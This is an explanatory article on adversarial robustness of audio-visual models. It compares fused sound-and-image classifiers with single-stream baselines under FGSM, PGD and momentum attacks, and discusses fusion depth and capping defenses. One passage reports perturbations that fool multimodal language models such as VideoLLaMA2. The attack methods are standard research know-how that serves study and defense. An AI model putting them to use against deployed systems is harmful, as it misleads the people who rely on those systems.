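# Whether combining sound and image makes models robust to attacks on one of them

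## What does it mean for a second stream to make a model more robust?

An audio-visual model is a machine-learning system that produces one output from both the sound and the picture of a recording. Such models can recognize events in video clips, transcribe speech with the help of lip movements, check a person's identity from voice and face, or answer questions about a clip. Each of the two inputs is called a stream, and a model that combines features or scores from both streams is called a fused model.

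An attacker can often make a neural network fail by changing its input very slightly. Suppose the attacker can alter only one stream, such as the sound track. The video still carries evidence for the right answer, so a fused model might hold up where a sound-only model would fail. Whether the fused model counts as more robust depends on how strong the attack is and which model we compare it with.

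### Two encoders and a fusion step

Most audio-visual models have an encoder for each stream and a fusion step that combines the encoders' outputs. An encoder is a network that turns raw input into a feature vector, a list of numbers summarizing that input. In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) built a simple model that recognizes events such as cello playing or wood chopping. One encoder takes the sound waveform, the other takes a video frame, and both produce feature vectors of the same length. The fusion step joins the two vectors end to end, and a last layer converts the result into a probability for each kind of event.

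In symbols, with $x_a$ for the sound, $x_v$ for the video, $g_a$ and $g_v$ for the encoders and $h$ for everything after them, the model is

$$F(x_a, x_v) = h\big(g_a(x_a),\, g_v(x_v)\big).$$

Designers can fuse the streams at different depths. Early fusion joins the raw or barely processed streams and feeds them to a single network. Middle fusion passes each stream through its own encoder and then combines the feature vectors, as in Tian and Xu's classifier. Late fusion gives each stream its own complete model and combines only the final scores, for instance by averaging them.

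### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it, is an input similar to the original that changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. The adversarial perturbation is the difference between the two inputs. To find one, the attacker uses the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the correct label $y$. Training pushes the loss down. The attacker holds the model fixed and pushes the loss up by adjusting the input:

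$$\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_a+\delta_a,\; x_v+\delta_v),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_a\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a,\;\; \|\delta_v\|_\infty \le \epsilon_v .$$

Here $\delta_a$ and $\delta_v$ are the changes to sound and video. The bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any one audio sample or pixel, and epsilon, the perturbation budget, caps that change. The formula describes a single-stream attack on the sound when $\epsilon_v = 0$ or on the video when $\epsilon_a = 0$, and a two-stream attack when both budgets are above zero. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, formulate the single-stream case for any number of inputs, with one perturbed and the rest clean.

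An epsilon is hard to interpret without its scale. Yang and colleagues allowed a change of 8/256 in video frames, which is eight steps on a brightness scale of 256, and 0.8 in the sound. Their sound input was a spectrogram, a chart of the strength of each frequency over time, so the 0.8 is in different units from both the 8/256 and an epsilon on a raw waveform.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain how a change of a few brightness steps can matter. Such a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. For example, with one second of sound at 16,000 samples, weights of size 0.1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 (invented figures),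 the score moves by 1.6 even though no sample moves by more than 0.001. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.01, because the changes mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. A model's tolerance of ordinary noise is therefore poor evidence about its tolerance of an attack.

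The formula above describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong answer and minimizes the loss for that answer instead (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*). The attack success rate is the share of originally correct outputs that an untargeted attack turns wrong or, for targeted attacks, the share of attempts that produce the chosen answer.

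### How the attacker finds it

The quickest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every audio sample or pixel, the gradient's sign tells whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The attacker then moves every value by the full epsilon in the harmful direction, once:

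$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big).$$

On a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, this single step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with an epsilon of 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

One large step can overshoot in a deep network because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each. After each step, the attacker projects the result back into the allowed range by moving any value more than epsilon from its original to the edge of that range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on image classifiers from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence,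 though not proof, that an attacker using only gradients will rarely do much better. Accuracy under any particular attack is best read as an upper limit, because a stronger attack within the same budget could lower it.

Both methods need the gradient of the model under attack, which an attacker can compute with the model's weights. Attacks that use this access are called white-box attacks. NIST notes that assuming the attacker has the weights is a very strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test the worst case. In a transfer attack, an attacker without the weights computes the perturbation on another model and hopes that it also works on the target.

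Small steps turn out to be a mixed blessing for transfer, because they can fit the perturbation too closely to the model that supplied the gradients. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, proposed a remedy, now usually known as the momentum iterative method (MIM). At each step the attacker adds the new gradient to a decaying sum of the earlier ones and follows the sign of the sum, so that one odd gradient cannot turn the search aside. Dong and colleagues computed attacks on one image classifier, Inception v3, and then tried the same altered images on its relative Inception v4:

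| Method | Success rate on Inception v3 (white-box) | Success rate on Inception v4 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| Repeated steps, no momentum | 100.0% | 22.8% |
| Repeated steps with momentum (MIM) | 100.0% | 48.8% |

Perturbations that always succeeded against the first model failed at least half the time against the second. A fused model that withstands a transfer attack may therefore still be highly vulnerable to a white-box attack.

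Once a model has a defense, it also matters whether an attack is ordinary or adaptive. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines adaptive attacks as those designed to target a given defense. Suppose a system rejects clips in which the lips and the sound do not match. An attacker using an ordinary attack on the sound tries only to cause a wrong transcript, but one using an adaptive attack also tries to get a passing match score.

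### More robust than what?

Suppose an attacker perturbs the sound of a set of test clips, and three models classify them. The accuracies here are invented:

| Model | No attack | Sound under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 70% | 5% |
| Video only | 75% | 75% |
| Fused | 85% | 40% |

Whether the video made the fused model more robust depends on the baseline. Under attack, the fused model is 35 percentage points more accurate than the sound-only model, the attacked-stream baseline, which shows that the second stream helped. But it is 35 points less accurate than the video-only model, the clean-stream baseline. The video-only model never receives the perturbed sound, so its accuracy stays at 75% however large epsilon grows. A fused model that falls below this baseline does worse with both streams than it could have done with the clean one alone, and in that sense fusion does harm.

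The attacked-stream baseline matters to someone deciding whether to add a camera to a sound-only system. The clean-stream baseline matters to someone who already has both streams and suspects that the sound is under attack, since they could switch the sound off. This second baseline is a demanding standard because it assumes that somebody knows which stream to trust, and a fused model in ordinary use doesn't have that information.

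The attacked-stream baseline is sometimes the higher of the two. Suppose an attacker changes the video only faintly, so that the video-only model drops from 75% to 73% and the fused model scores 72%. The fused model then beats its clean-stream baseline, the sound-only model at 70%, but not its attacked-stream baseline. As epsilon grows, the attacked-stream baseline falls and becomes easier to beat, so a result at a single epsilon can make the fused model look better than it is.

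A fair test also computes a separate perturbation for the attacked-stream baseline, using the same method and budget as for the fused model. If a researcher instead reuses the fused model's perturbation on a sound-only baseline, the baseline is subject only to a transfer attack and will probably look more robust than it is.

Yang and colleagues also measure the gap between a model's performance on clean data and its performance under a single-stream attack. In the first example, that gap is 45 points for the fused model and 65 for the sound-only one. The gap shows how sensitive a model is to the attack, but it can also be small just because the model's clean accuracy is poor and has little room to fall.

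A nominally fused model can also do well under attacks on the sound by ignoring its sound input. It will match the clean-stream baseline under every such attack, but its accuracy will collapse when the attacker targets the video. Tian and Xu warn about this shortcut, which they call modality bias, in their evaluation of defenses. To support a claim of robustness, researchers therefore need to attack each stream in turn and report accuracy on clean clips.

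### People and mismatched faces

Experiments by Yang and colleagues, and by Tian and Xu, went against the reasonable expectation that a second stream makes a model more robust. The engineering argument for it, as Yang and colleagues give it, is that when several inputs carry redundant information, a model should be able to answer correctly from the ones that remain clean, and that separate sensors seldom fail together.

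Human hearing is another reason to hope that a second stream makes a model more robust. People understand speech better when they can see the speaker, and Tian and Xu cite psychological research showing that input from several senses makes human perception robust. But that benefit depends on the senses agreeing. When they disagree, what people see can change what they hear. This is called the McGurk effect, after Harry McGurk, who described it with John MacDonald in 1976. If a recording of the syllable "baa" accompanies a face mouthing "vaa", many listeners hear "vaa" or "gaa". The illusion persists even in people who know about it, though its strength varies considerably between people and between languages.

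Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, asked how much everyday speech is open to the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes what a listener hears. They dubbed unaltered speech over video of the same speaker saying something else. In a preliminary test with ten listeners, vowels were hard to confuse, but ten consonants were not. For example, a spoken "p" over lips forming a "t" could sound like "t" or "k".

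They then drew 200 common words from a corpus of novels and made dubbed videos for the 147 that contained a susceptible consonant. Twenty new participants each watched videos of half of these words and listened to the other half without video. They got 10.0% of the words wrong from sound alone and 24.8% wrong when the face didn't match the sound.

This was a single-stream attack on the video, and the clean-stream baseline was hearing the sound alone. The viewers fell below that baseline, understanding fewer words than they would have with their eyes shut. The size of the effect may differ for other words and speakers, because Guan and Valiant chose the 147 words for their susceptibility and all the clips came from one speaker.

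A larger online experiment used short sentences from the novel *Little Women*, with 1,306 participants and a single viewing of each clip. Errors rose from 13.4% with the original video to 32.8% with the dubbed one. One viewer heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates". The experiment compared dubbed video with matching video, not with sound alone, so it shows how sensitive people are to mismatched video but not whether they would have done better without any. It is harder to tell how common such sentences are. Guan and Valiant report that 23 videos raised the error rate by more than 10% and put this at 11.5% of 200 sampled sentences, but elsewhere they give the sample as 300, which would make it under 8%. The number of videos they report also varies between 30 and 32.

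Guan and Valiant say that the McGurk effect is not strictly the human counterpart of an adversarial example. An adversarial perturbation stays within a small epsilon of an ordinary input, whereas a dubbed face is a large change and unlike anything people normally meet. The error is also easier to explain, because listeners use lip movements as evidence about speech and the dubbed lips supply false evidence. Tian and Xu nonetheless drew on the effect for their tests, in which they attacked the sound and the video of event classifiers separately and then together.

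## Does combining sound and image protect event classifiers?

Tian and Xu were among the first to attack an audio-visual event classifier one stream at a time. They also tested sound-only and image-only models, so we can compare the combined model with one that uses only the attacked stream and one that uses only the clean stream.

### The clips and the classifier

Tian and Xu ran their main experiments on two collections of video clips. MIT-MUSIC has 520 videos of solo performances on 11 instruments, of which they kept 104 for testing. Kinetics-Sounds has 15,516 ten-second YouTube clips of 27 human activities, such as ripping paper or tap dancing, and in some of them the sound has little to do with the picture. Its test set has 3,103 clips. In a supplement, Tian and Xu repeated the tests on a third collection, AVE, with 402 test videos covering 28 kinds of event.

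The classifier takes six seconds of sound from each clip and one still frame from the middle of those six seconds. A network of eight convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters along the waveform, turns the sound into 512 numbers. Tian and Xu used a pretrained ResNet18, a standard image network, to turn the frame into another 512.

The attacks were FGSM and ten-step versions of PGD and MIM.

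### Two baselines, two answers

The fairest comparison comes from an FGSM attack with an epsilon of 0.06, because Tian and Xu ran it on the fused model and on both single-stream models. The figures are percentages of test clips that each model recognized:

| Model and condition | MIT-MUSIC | Kinetics-Sounds | AVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused, no attack | 88.46 | 72.42 | 70.40 |
| **Sound under attack:** fused | 51.92 | 36.40 | 40.55 |
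| Sound only, attacked | 0.00 | 1.87 | 1.24 |
| Image only, clean | 81.73 | 66.08 | 65.17 |
| **Image under attack:** fused | 45.19 | 26.35 | 24.88 |
| Image only, attacked | 11.54 | 18.72 | 17.66 |
| Sound only, clean | 59.62 | 35.99 | 29.85 |

On Kinetics-Sounds, the fused model is 36.40% accurate when the attacker perturbs the sound. A sound-only model under the same attack falls to 1.87%, which is worse than guessing at random among 27 activities. Adding the image therefore raises accuracy under this attack by more than 34 points. But the image-only model, which this attack does not affect, scores 66.08%, nearly 30 points above the fused model. The pattern is the same, with smaller gaps, when the attacker perturbs the image. The fused model scores 26.35%, above the attacked image-only model at 18.72% but below the clean sound-only model at 35.99%.

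So fusion protects the classifier compared with relying on the attacked stream alone, but harms it compared with relying on the clean stream alone. Tian and Xu report only the harm in their abstract. Both findings hold in all three datasets, whichever stream is attacked, though the evidence is sometimes weak. On AVE, the fused model under an image attack recognizes 100 of the 402 test videos and the clean sound-only model recognizes 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gaps on Kinetics-Sounds, which has a much larger test set, are far too wide to be due to chance.

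Without an attack, adding sound to the image raises accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds by about 6 points, from 66.08% to 72.42%. An FGSM attack on the sound lowers the fused model's accuracy by about 36 points. Which model is more accurate overall depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker uses FGSM to perturb the sound of a share $p$ of the clips, the fused model's accuracy is $72.42 - 36.02p$, which stays above the image-only model's 66.08 as long as $p$ is below about 0.18, or roughly one clip in six.

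### Stronger attacks and larger budgets

FGSM is a weak attack, and the supplement also has results for MIM, a stronger one, at the same epsilon of 0.06. On Kinetics-Sounds, the fused model drops to 11.18% when MIM perturbs the sound. That is 11 points above the attacked sound-only model (0.10%) but 55 points below the clean image-only model. When MIM perturbs the image, the fused model scores 9.63%, about 4 points above the attacked image-only model and 26 below the clean sound-only model. Compared with FGSM, MIM shrinks the benefit of fusion, increases the harm, and lowers the break-even share of attacked clips from 18% to about 10%.

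On MIT-MUSIC, the image-only model scores 11.54% under both MIM and FGSM, while on the other two collections its accuracy under MIM is about a third of its accuracy under FGSM. The match may be a coincidence, since 11.54% is just 12 videos, or the figure may have been copied from one table to the other. Either way, the fused model's 5-point lead under MIM, 16.35% to 11.54%, is weak evidence.

In the main paper, Tian and Xu also attacked the fused model with all three methods at larger budgets (accuracy in percent):

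| Attack | MIT-MUSIC: sound | MIT-MUSIC: image | MIT-MUSIC: both | Kinetics-Sounds: sound | Kinetics-Sounds: image | Kinetics-Sounds: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.00 | 25.00 | 15.38 | 33.38 | 15.08 | 8.18 |
| PGD | 13.46 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 6.22 | 1.90 | 0.77 |
| MIM | 6.73 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 3.87 | 1.55 | 0.32 |

The FGSM figures for single-stream attacks are lower here than in the previous table because epsilon is 0.12 instead of 0.06. For two-stream attacks, epsilon is still 0.06 per stream and the two sets of results nearly match (15.38% in both for MIT-MUSIC, 8.18% and 8.09% for Kinetics-Sounds), which supports this explanation. Tian and Xu give no attacked-stream baselines for 0.12, so the fused model can be compared only with the clean stream, and it does far worse. When MIM attacks the sound and the image is clean, the model recognizes 3.87% of the Kinetics-Sounds clips,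 while the image alone would have given 66.08%.

When the attacker perturbs both streams using FGSM at 0.06, the fused model narrowly beats the attacked image-only model on MIT-MUSIC (15.38% against 11.54%) but loses to it on Kinetics-Sounds (about 8% against 18.72%). Under MIM, it loses on all three collections. The comparison slightly disadvantages the fused model, since a two-stream attacker has more inputs to change.

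The size of these perturbations is uncertain, which makes it hard to judge how realistic the attack is. Tian and Xu's graphs of accuracy against epsilon run only up to 0.012, a tenth of the largest budget in their tables, and the supplement doesn't give the scale of the audio samples or pixels. If the waveform runs from −1 to 1 and a recording has a typical (root-mean-square) level of 0.1, FGSM with an epsilon of 0.06 would add noise only about 4 decibels weaker than the recording, which anyone would hear. With an epsilon of 0.006, the noise would be about 24 decibels weaker and much easier to miss. Models within a table can still be compared, because they were all attacked with the same budget, but the epsilons can't be compared with those of other studies.

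The graphs show that the fused model scores higher than the single-stream models on clean clips, as expected, and falls below them only as the perturbation grows. Fusion therefore does no harm by either baseline when the attack is faint enough.

Tian and Xu also attacked a related model that marks where in the picture a sound comes from. It divides the frame into cells and compares the sound's feature vector $f_a$ with the feature vector $f_v^i$ of each cell, which gives cell $i$ the weight

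$$w_i = \frac{\exp(f_a^\top f_v^i)}{\sum_j \exp(f_a^\top f_v^j)}.$$

Because the audio feature $f_a$ enters every attention weight, a perturbed sound can shift the model's attention within an unaltered frame. In the examples Tian and Xu show, including one of a cello player, attacking only the sound shifted the model's attention away from the correct region. They chose these examples for illustration and give no accuracy figures, so it's unclear how often this happens.

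### Does it matter how the features are combined?

The results so far come from a model that joins the two feature vectors end to end, which is called concatenation. Tian and Xu compared this with four other ways of combining them, using FGSM on MIT-MUSIC. FiLM, a method from earlier work on answering questions about images, uses the sound to rescale the image features. The two gated methods use the function $\sigma$, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that each stream turns the other's features up or down. The accuracies are again in percent:

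| Method | Combined features | No attack | Sound attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $f_a + f_v$ | 88.46 | 35.58 | 45.19 | 3.85 |
| Concatenation | $[f_a;\, f_v]$ | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| FiLM | $\alpha(f_a)\cdot f_v + f_a$ | 83.65 | 28.85 | 39.42 | 3.85 |
| Gated sum | $\sigma(f_a)\cdot f_v + \sigma(f_v)\cdot f_a$ | 89.42 | 33.65 | 44.23 | 4.81 |
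| Gated concatenation | $[\sigma(f_a)\cdot f_v;\, \sigma(f_v)\cdot f_a]$ | 89.42 | 45.19 | 43.27 | 13.46 |

The test set has 104 videos, so each video changes accuracy by almost one percentage point, and many of these differences mean little. When the attacker perturbs only the image, the five methods recognize between 41 and 47 videos, which is no evidence that any of them is better. Plain and gated concatenation also differ little.

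The gap between concatenation and the sum under a two-stream attack is more convincing. Concatenation gets 16 videos right and the sum gets 4. Both methods were tested on the same videos, so the comparison depends on the videos that only one of them got right. Even in the case least favorable to concatenation, where no video was classified correctly by both methods, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 only about 1% of the time. The gap under a sound attack, 54 videos to 37, also favors concatenation but is weaker evidence. However, Tian and Xu report a single figure for each method, with no repeated training runs, and another run might have changed the figures by a few videos.

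Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the streams during fusion makes a model weaker against two-stream attacks, but their figures fit this explanation poorly. Gated concatenation does nearly as well as plain concatenation even though each stream alters the other, and a plain sum does as badly as FiLM even though its streams don't alter each other. The two better methods keep a separate list of features for each stream, so the last layer can learn different weights for each. After a sum, the last layer has to apply the same weights $W$ to both streams, because $W(f_a + f_v) = Wf_a + Wf_v$. This difference could be the real cause, but Tian and Xu did not test it.

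With all five methods, the fused model does worse than a model that uses only the unattacked input. It scores well below the image-only model's 81.73% when the sound is attacked, and well below the sound-only model's 59.62% when the image is attacked.

### Where in the network should the streams meet?

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) compared early, middle and late fusion on a much larger scale in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition Through the Lens of Adversary*. They used AudioSet, Google's collection of about 2 million ten-second YouTube clips with labels for 527 kinds of sound event. Their sound network passes a spectrogram with 400 time steps and 64 frequency bands through ten convolutional layers. Two transformer blocks then process each moment using information from the whole clip. A second network summarizes the video.

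In early fusion, Li and colleagues attached the video summary directly to the spectrogram. They tried two versions of middle fusion, attaching the summary either just before or just after the transformer blocks. In late fusion, they combined only the final predictions.

The attacker perturbed only the sound, using a universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every clip. Li and colleagues computed it by PGD on the training clips and tried it on the test clips. An attacker who can tailor the perturbation to each clip has more freedom, so the scores under attack are probably flattering. The budget was 0.3 in the L2 norm, which limits the overall size of the perturbation instead of its largest entry:

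$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le 0.3.$$

This allows a change of less than 0.002 to each of the spectrogram's 25,600 entries if spread evenly. It has no simple relation to Tian and Xu's epsilon.

Since a clip can contain several events, Li and colleagues measured mean average precision instead of accuracy. For each kind of event, the model ranks all clips by how likely they are to contain it, and the score is higher when the clips that do contain it are nearer the top. The score is 1 if the ranking for every event is perfect.

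| Model | No attack | Sound under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.392 | 0.104 |
| Early fusion | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Middle fusion, before the transformer blocks | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Middle fusion, after the transformer blocks | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Late fusion | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The later the model combines sound and video, the more of its performance it keeps under attack. Late fusion keeps about three fifths of its clean score, and early fusion keeps about a sixth. Early fusion scores below the attacked sound-only model, which would mean that adding video did harm even by the more lenient of the two baselines.

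That last comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the unrestricted search evidently missed the best attack on the sound-only model. Li and colleagues also attacked that model with perturbations confined to the lower frequencies, which cut its score to 0.077 within the same budget. A perturbation free to use every frequency should do at least as much damage, since it could leave the higher ones unchanged. The true baseline is therefore 0.077 or lower. Early fusion scored about the same, so the video gave little or no protection. Middle and late fusion still scored well above the baseline.

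The late-fusion model was also the largest of the four, with a full-sized branch for each stream, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of the fusion point. The choice of sound network mattered a great deal too. A sound-only ResNet scored 0.214 under an attack with the same budget, as much as the better of the two middle-fusion models scored with clean video. Li and colleagues suspect that shortcut connections in the ResNet obscure the gradients on which the attack relies. If so, the ResNet may be less robust than its score suggests.

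An average over 527 kinds of event also hides wide variation. When Li and colleagues attacked their sound-only model with a smaller budget of 0.1, its score fell from 0.765 to 0.605 for speech, but from 0.865 to 0.002 for change ringing, a style of bell ringing.

Li and colleagues report no video-only model, so their results can't show whether any of these fused models would have done better without sound.

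### Attacking either stream on AudioSet

Two years later, the same group returned to AudioSet in *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022). They attacked each stream of a single middle-fusion model in turn, using PGD with 20 steps and an L2 budget of 0.1. The fused model's mean average precision fell from 0.427 to 0.310 when the sound was attacked and to 0.339 when the video was attacked. A sound-only model fell from 0.383 to 0.183. The clean video therefore helped considerably against an attack on the sound, although some of the difference may come from the networks, since the clean sound-only score appears to belong to a different design, PANNs. When both streams were attacked, the fused model scored 0.182, practically the same as the sound-only model under attack. As in 2020, there was no video-only baseline.

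Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models with several streams are not necessarily more robust. They give a short proof for a classifier that adds a sound score to a video score and picks one of two answers according to the sign of the total. Suppose the correct answer is negative, the sound score is −3 and the video score is +2 (invented numbers). The video score has the wrong sign, but the total of −1 is still correct. An attacker who raises the sound score to −1 makes the total +1, which is wrong. A sound-only model would still answer correctly, because its score is still negative. So there can be clips on which an attack too weak to fool the sound-only model fools the fused one.

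The argument is valid, but it applies only to clips on which one stream already favors the wrong answer. If the video score had been −2, the attacker would have had to push the sound score from −3 past +2, and fusion would have made the attack harder. The proof shows that clips with one misleading stream can exist, but whether fusion helps on average depends on how common they are. In the AudioSet results, fusion helps more than it hurts when only the sound is attacked.

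On Kinetics-Sounds, Li and colleagues' fused model scored 86.5% on clean clips and 85.6% with the sound under attack, but only 6.6% with the video under attack and 5.0% with both. By contrast, Tian and Xu's fused model lost half its accuracy to a sound attack on a version of the same dataset. The two experiments used different networks, sound features and perturbation budgets, and Li and colleagues gave their model moving video where Tian and Xu used a single frame. Li and colleagues attribute their result to the video dominating the decision. That would be the modality bias that Tian and Xu warn about, and it makes the 85.6% weak evidence that fusion protects the model.

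### What later work has repeated

The advantage of concatenation over summing has partly held up. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained eight convolutional classifiers on Kinetics-Sounds, four with each method, and perturbed both streams. The concatenation models were again harder to fool in transfer attacks. The advantage faded when the team computed a perturbation on seven models and tried it on the eighth. Even FGSM then reached an average success rate of up to 79.9% against the concatenation models, and the team's own attacks always fooled every model.

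Perturbations from these small classifiers also worked on VideoLLaMA2, a much larger language model that takes in video and sound. Zhang and colleagues asked it to name the main object making the sound in 100 altered clips. Their attack led to 74 wrong answers, compared with 41 for the best rival method, which suggests that many of the errors came from the attack rather than the model's ordinary mistakes. Because the attack altered both the sound and the image, the test can't show whether leaving one of them clean would have helped.

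*SoundBreak* (2026) comes closer to answering that question by attacking only the sound in models that combine sound, video and language. The attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time, so attacking one stream can be enough on these newer models too. They transferred poorly between architectures. Zhang and colleagues' attacks transferred better, but they perturbed both streams and used several models at once.

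Of these studies of event classifiers, only Tian and Xu's shows a fused model doing worse than the clean stream alone. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report a video-only model, and without one, a high attack success rate doesn't show whether fusion did worse.

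## Why can one attacked stream overrule a clean one?

Tian and Xu's fused classifier often gave a wrong answer when the clean image alone would have given the right one. This is largely because a typical fused model adds up the evidence from its streams, so an attacker who pushes one stream's evidence far enough in the wrong direction can outweigh anything the other contributes.

### A worked example

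Suppose a model chooses between two answers by adding a score from the sound to a score from the image, and a positive total gives the correct answer. On one clip (all figures here are invented), the sound score is +2 and the image score is +3, for a total of +5. Each score alone would give the correct answer, unlike in Li and colleagues' proof, where one stream was misleading before the attack.

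The sound score is a weighted sum of 16,000 audio samples, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.5. By Goodfellow and colleagues' rule for linear models, an attacker who can change each sample by up to $\epsilon$ can lower the score by $16{,}000 \times 0.5 \times \epsilon = 8{,}000\epsilon$. Kim and Ghosh (2019) found in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* that the same rule holds for a fused linear classifier if only the attacked source's weights are counted.

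| Epsilon | Sound only | Image only | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| 0.0002 | +0.4 | +3 | +3.4 |
| 0.0005 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| 0.001 | −6 | +3 | −3 |

The sound-only model fails once $8{,}000\epsilon$ exceeds 2, or when $\epsilon$ is above 0.00025. The fused model fails when $\epsilon$ is above 0.000625. Between those two values, the fused model does better than the sound-only model, but above 0.000625 it does worse than the image alone.

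Fusion forces the attacker to use noise 2.5 times as strong, but it doesn't limit the damage that noise can do. The stronger noise may still be easy to hide. If the recording has a typical level of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the attacker needs noise about 52 decibels weaker than the recording to defeat the sound-only model and about 44 decibels weaker to defeat the fused one. Few listeners would notice noise at either level.

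With more clean streams, the attacked stream's scores must be pushed further to outweigh them, but they still can be. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested this on EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of videos filmed by people as they cook, using a model that takes in video frames, motion and sound. When they attacked any one of the three, the model's accuracy at naming the action's verb fell from 59% to 0.2% or less. Models trained on only the two clean streams scored at least 50%, so those streams still contained evidence for the right answer. Averaging the scores of three separate models failed just as badly, as the example predicts, because an average is the sum divided by three. The damage was less complete in a test of whether a film reviewer's comments were positive or negative, where an attack on the sound left the concatenation model at 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

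The attacker in the example doesn't need to see the image, because the harmful direction for each audio sample depends only on that sample's weight. Deep networks are more complicated, but Yang, Lin and colleagues report that perturbations computed on a single-stream model also fooled the fused model, even though the attacker knew nothing about the other streams or how the model combined them.

### What a cap would buy, and what it costs

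Now suppose the designer caps the sound score at plus or minus 2, so that the model treats anything below −2 as −2. The worst fused score on this clip is then $-2 + 3 = +1$, which is correct however large epsilon grows. With a cap of $B$ on the sound, the fused score is

$$s = \min\big(B, \max(-B,\, s_a)\big) + s_v,$$

where $s_a$ and $s_v$ are the sound and image scores. No attack on the sound can make this negative if the image score is above $B$. The cap also costs nothing on this particular clip, because the clean sound score was already within the limit.

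Capping the sound score can cause errors when sound is the informative stream. If a dog barks out of view of the camera, the sound might score +6 and the image −3. Without a cap, the total is +3 and the model is right. With the sound capped at +2, the total is $2 - 3 = -1$, and the model is wrong even though nobody has attacked it. Detecting events that can be heard but not seen is a large part of the reason for adding a microphone, and a tight cap removes much of the microphone's value on those clips.

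The cap also makes attacks on the image easier. Suppose a clip has a sound score of +6 and an image score of +3. An attacker who perturbs the image must lower its score by more than 9 to change the uncapped model's answer, but by just over 5 if the sound score is capped at 2.

A looser cap avoids these drawbacks but gives up the guarantee. If clean sound scores always stay between -6 and +6, a cap at 6 doesn't change any clean answer. But it protects only clips with an image score above 6, so the original clip, at +3, is still vulnerable.

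Capping both streams does not make the model safe from an attack on either one. If both are capped at 2, an attacked sound score of −2 cancels out a clean image score of +2. When two streams have equal maximum influence, an attacker who fully controls one can always force at least a tie. Unequal caps break the tie, but only by deciding beforehand which stream wins a conflict. With three streams that get one vote each, two clean streams can outvote the attacked one. With two, the model would have to identify which stream the attacker has altered, and Tian and Xu suggest this as a direction for future models.

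Some late-fusion models already limit each stream's influence somewhat by averaging probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1, but that isn't enough on its own. If the image model gives the right answer a probability of 80%, and the attacked sound model gives it 1% and a wrong answer 99%, the right answer averages 40.5% and loses. The attacker can push the sound model close to certainty, while an unattacked image model is often much less certain.

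### How features outgrow their normal range

Most encoders don't cap their features. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a feature can be as large as its input makes it. The last layer learns its weights from clean clips, whose features stay within an ordinary range. Training includes no features ten times larger, so it never penalizes how the last layer would respond to them. In the linear example, doubling epsilon from 0.001 to 0.002 takes the sound score to −14, far outside the range of −6 to +6 assumed for clean recordings, and the model adds it in unchanged.

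Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of growth in image classifiers in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*. An adversarial patch is a small area of an image where the attacker can set the pixels to any value. The classifiers they studied compute a feature vector for each region of an image and then average the vectors. They placed a patch covering 5% of the image and compared the size of the change in the features at the patch with the average length of the clean feature vectors. In ResNet-50, the change was 1.05 times that average after an early stage and 3.39 times after the last. Because the network averages the vectors, a single very long one can dominate the result regardless of what the rest of the image shows.

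The regions of an image correspond here to the streams of a fused model. *PatchGuard* (2020), another defense for images, is based on the similar idea that an attacker who can corrupt only a few local features has to make their values abnormally high to change the answer. Yu and colleagues shorten overlong vectors, which is a cap in the sense used above, while *PatchGuard* finds and masks the region with the most evidence for a class.

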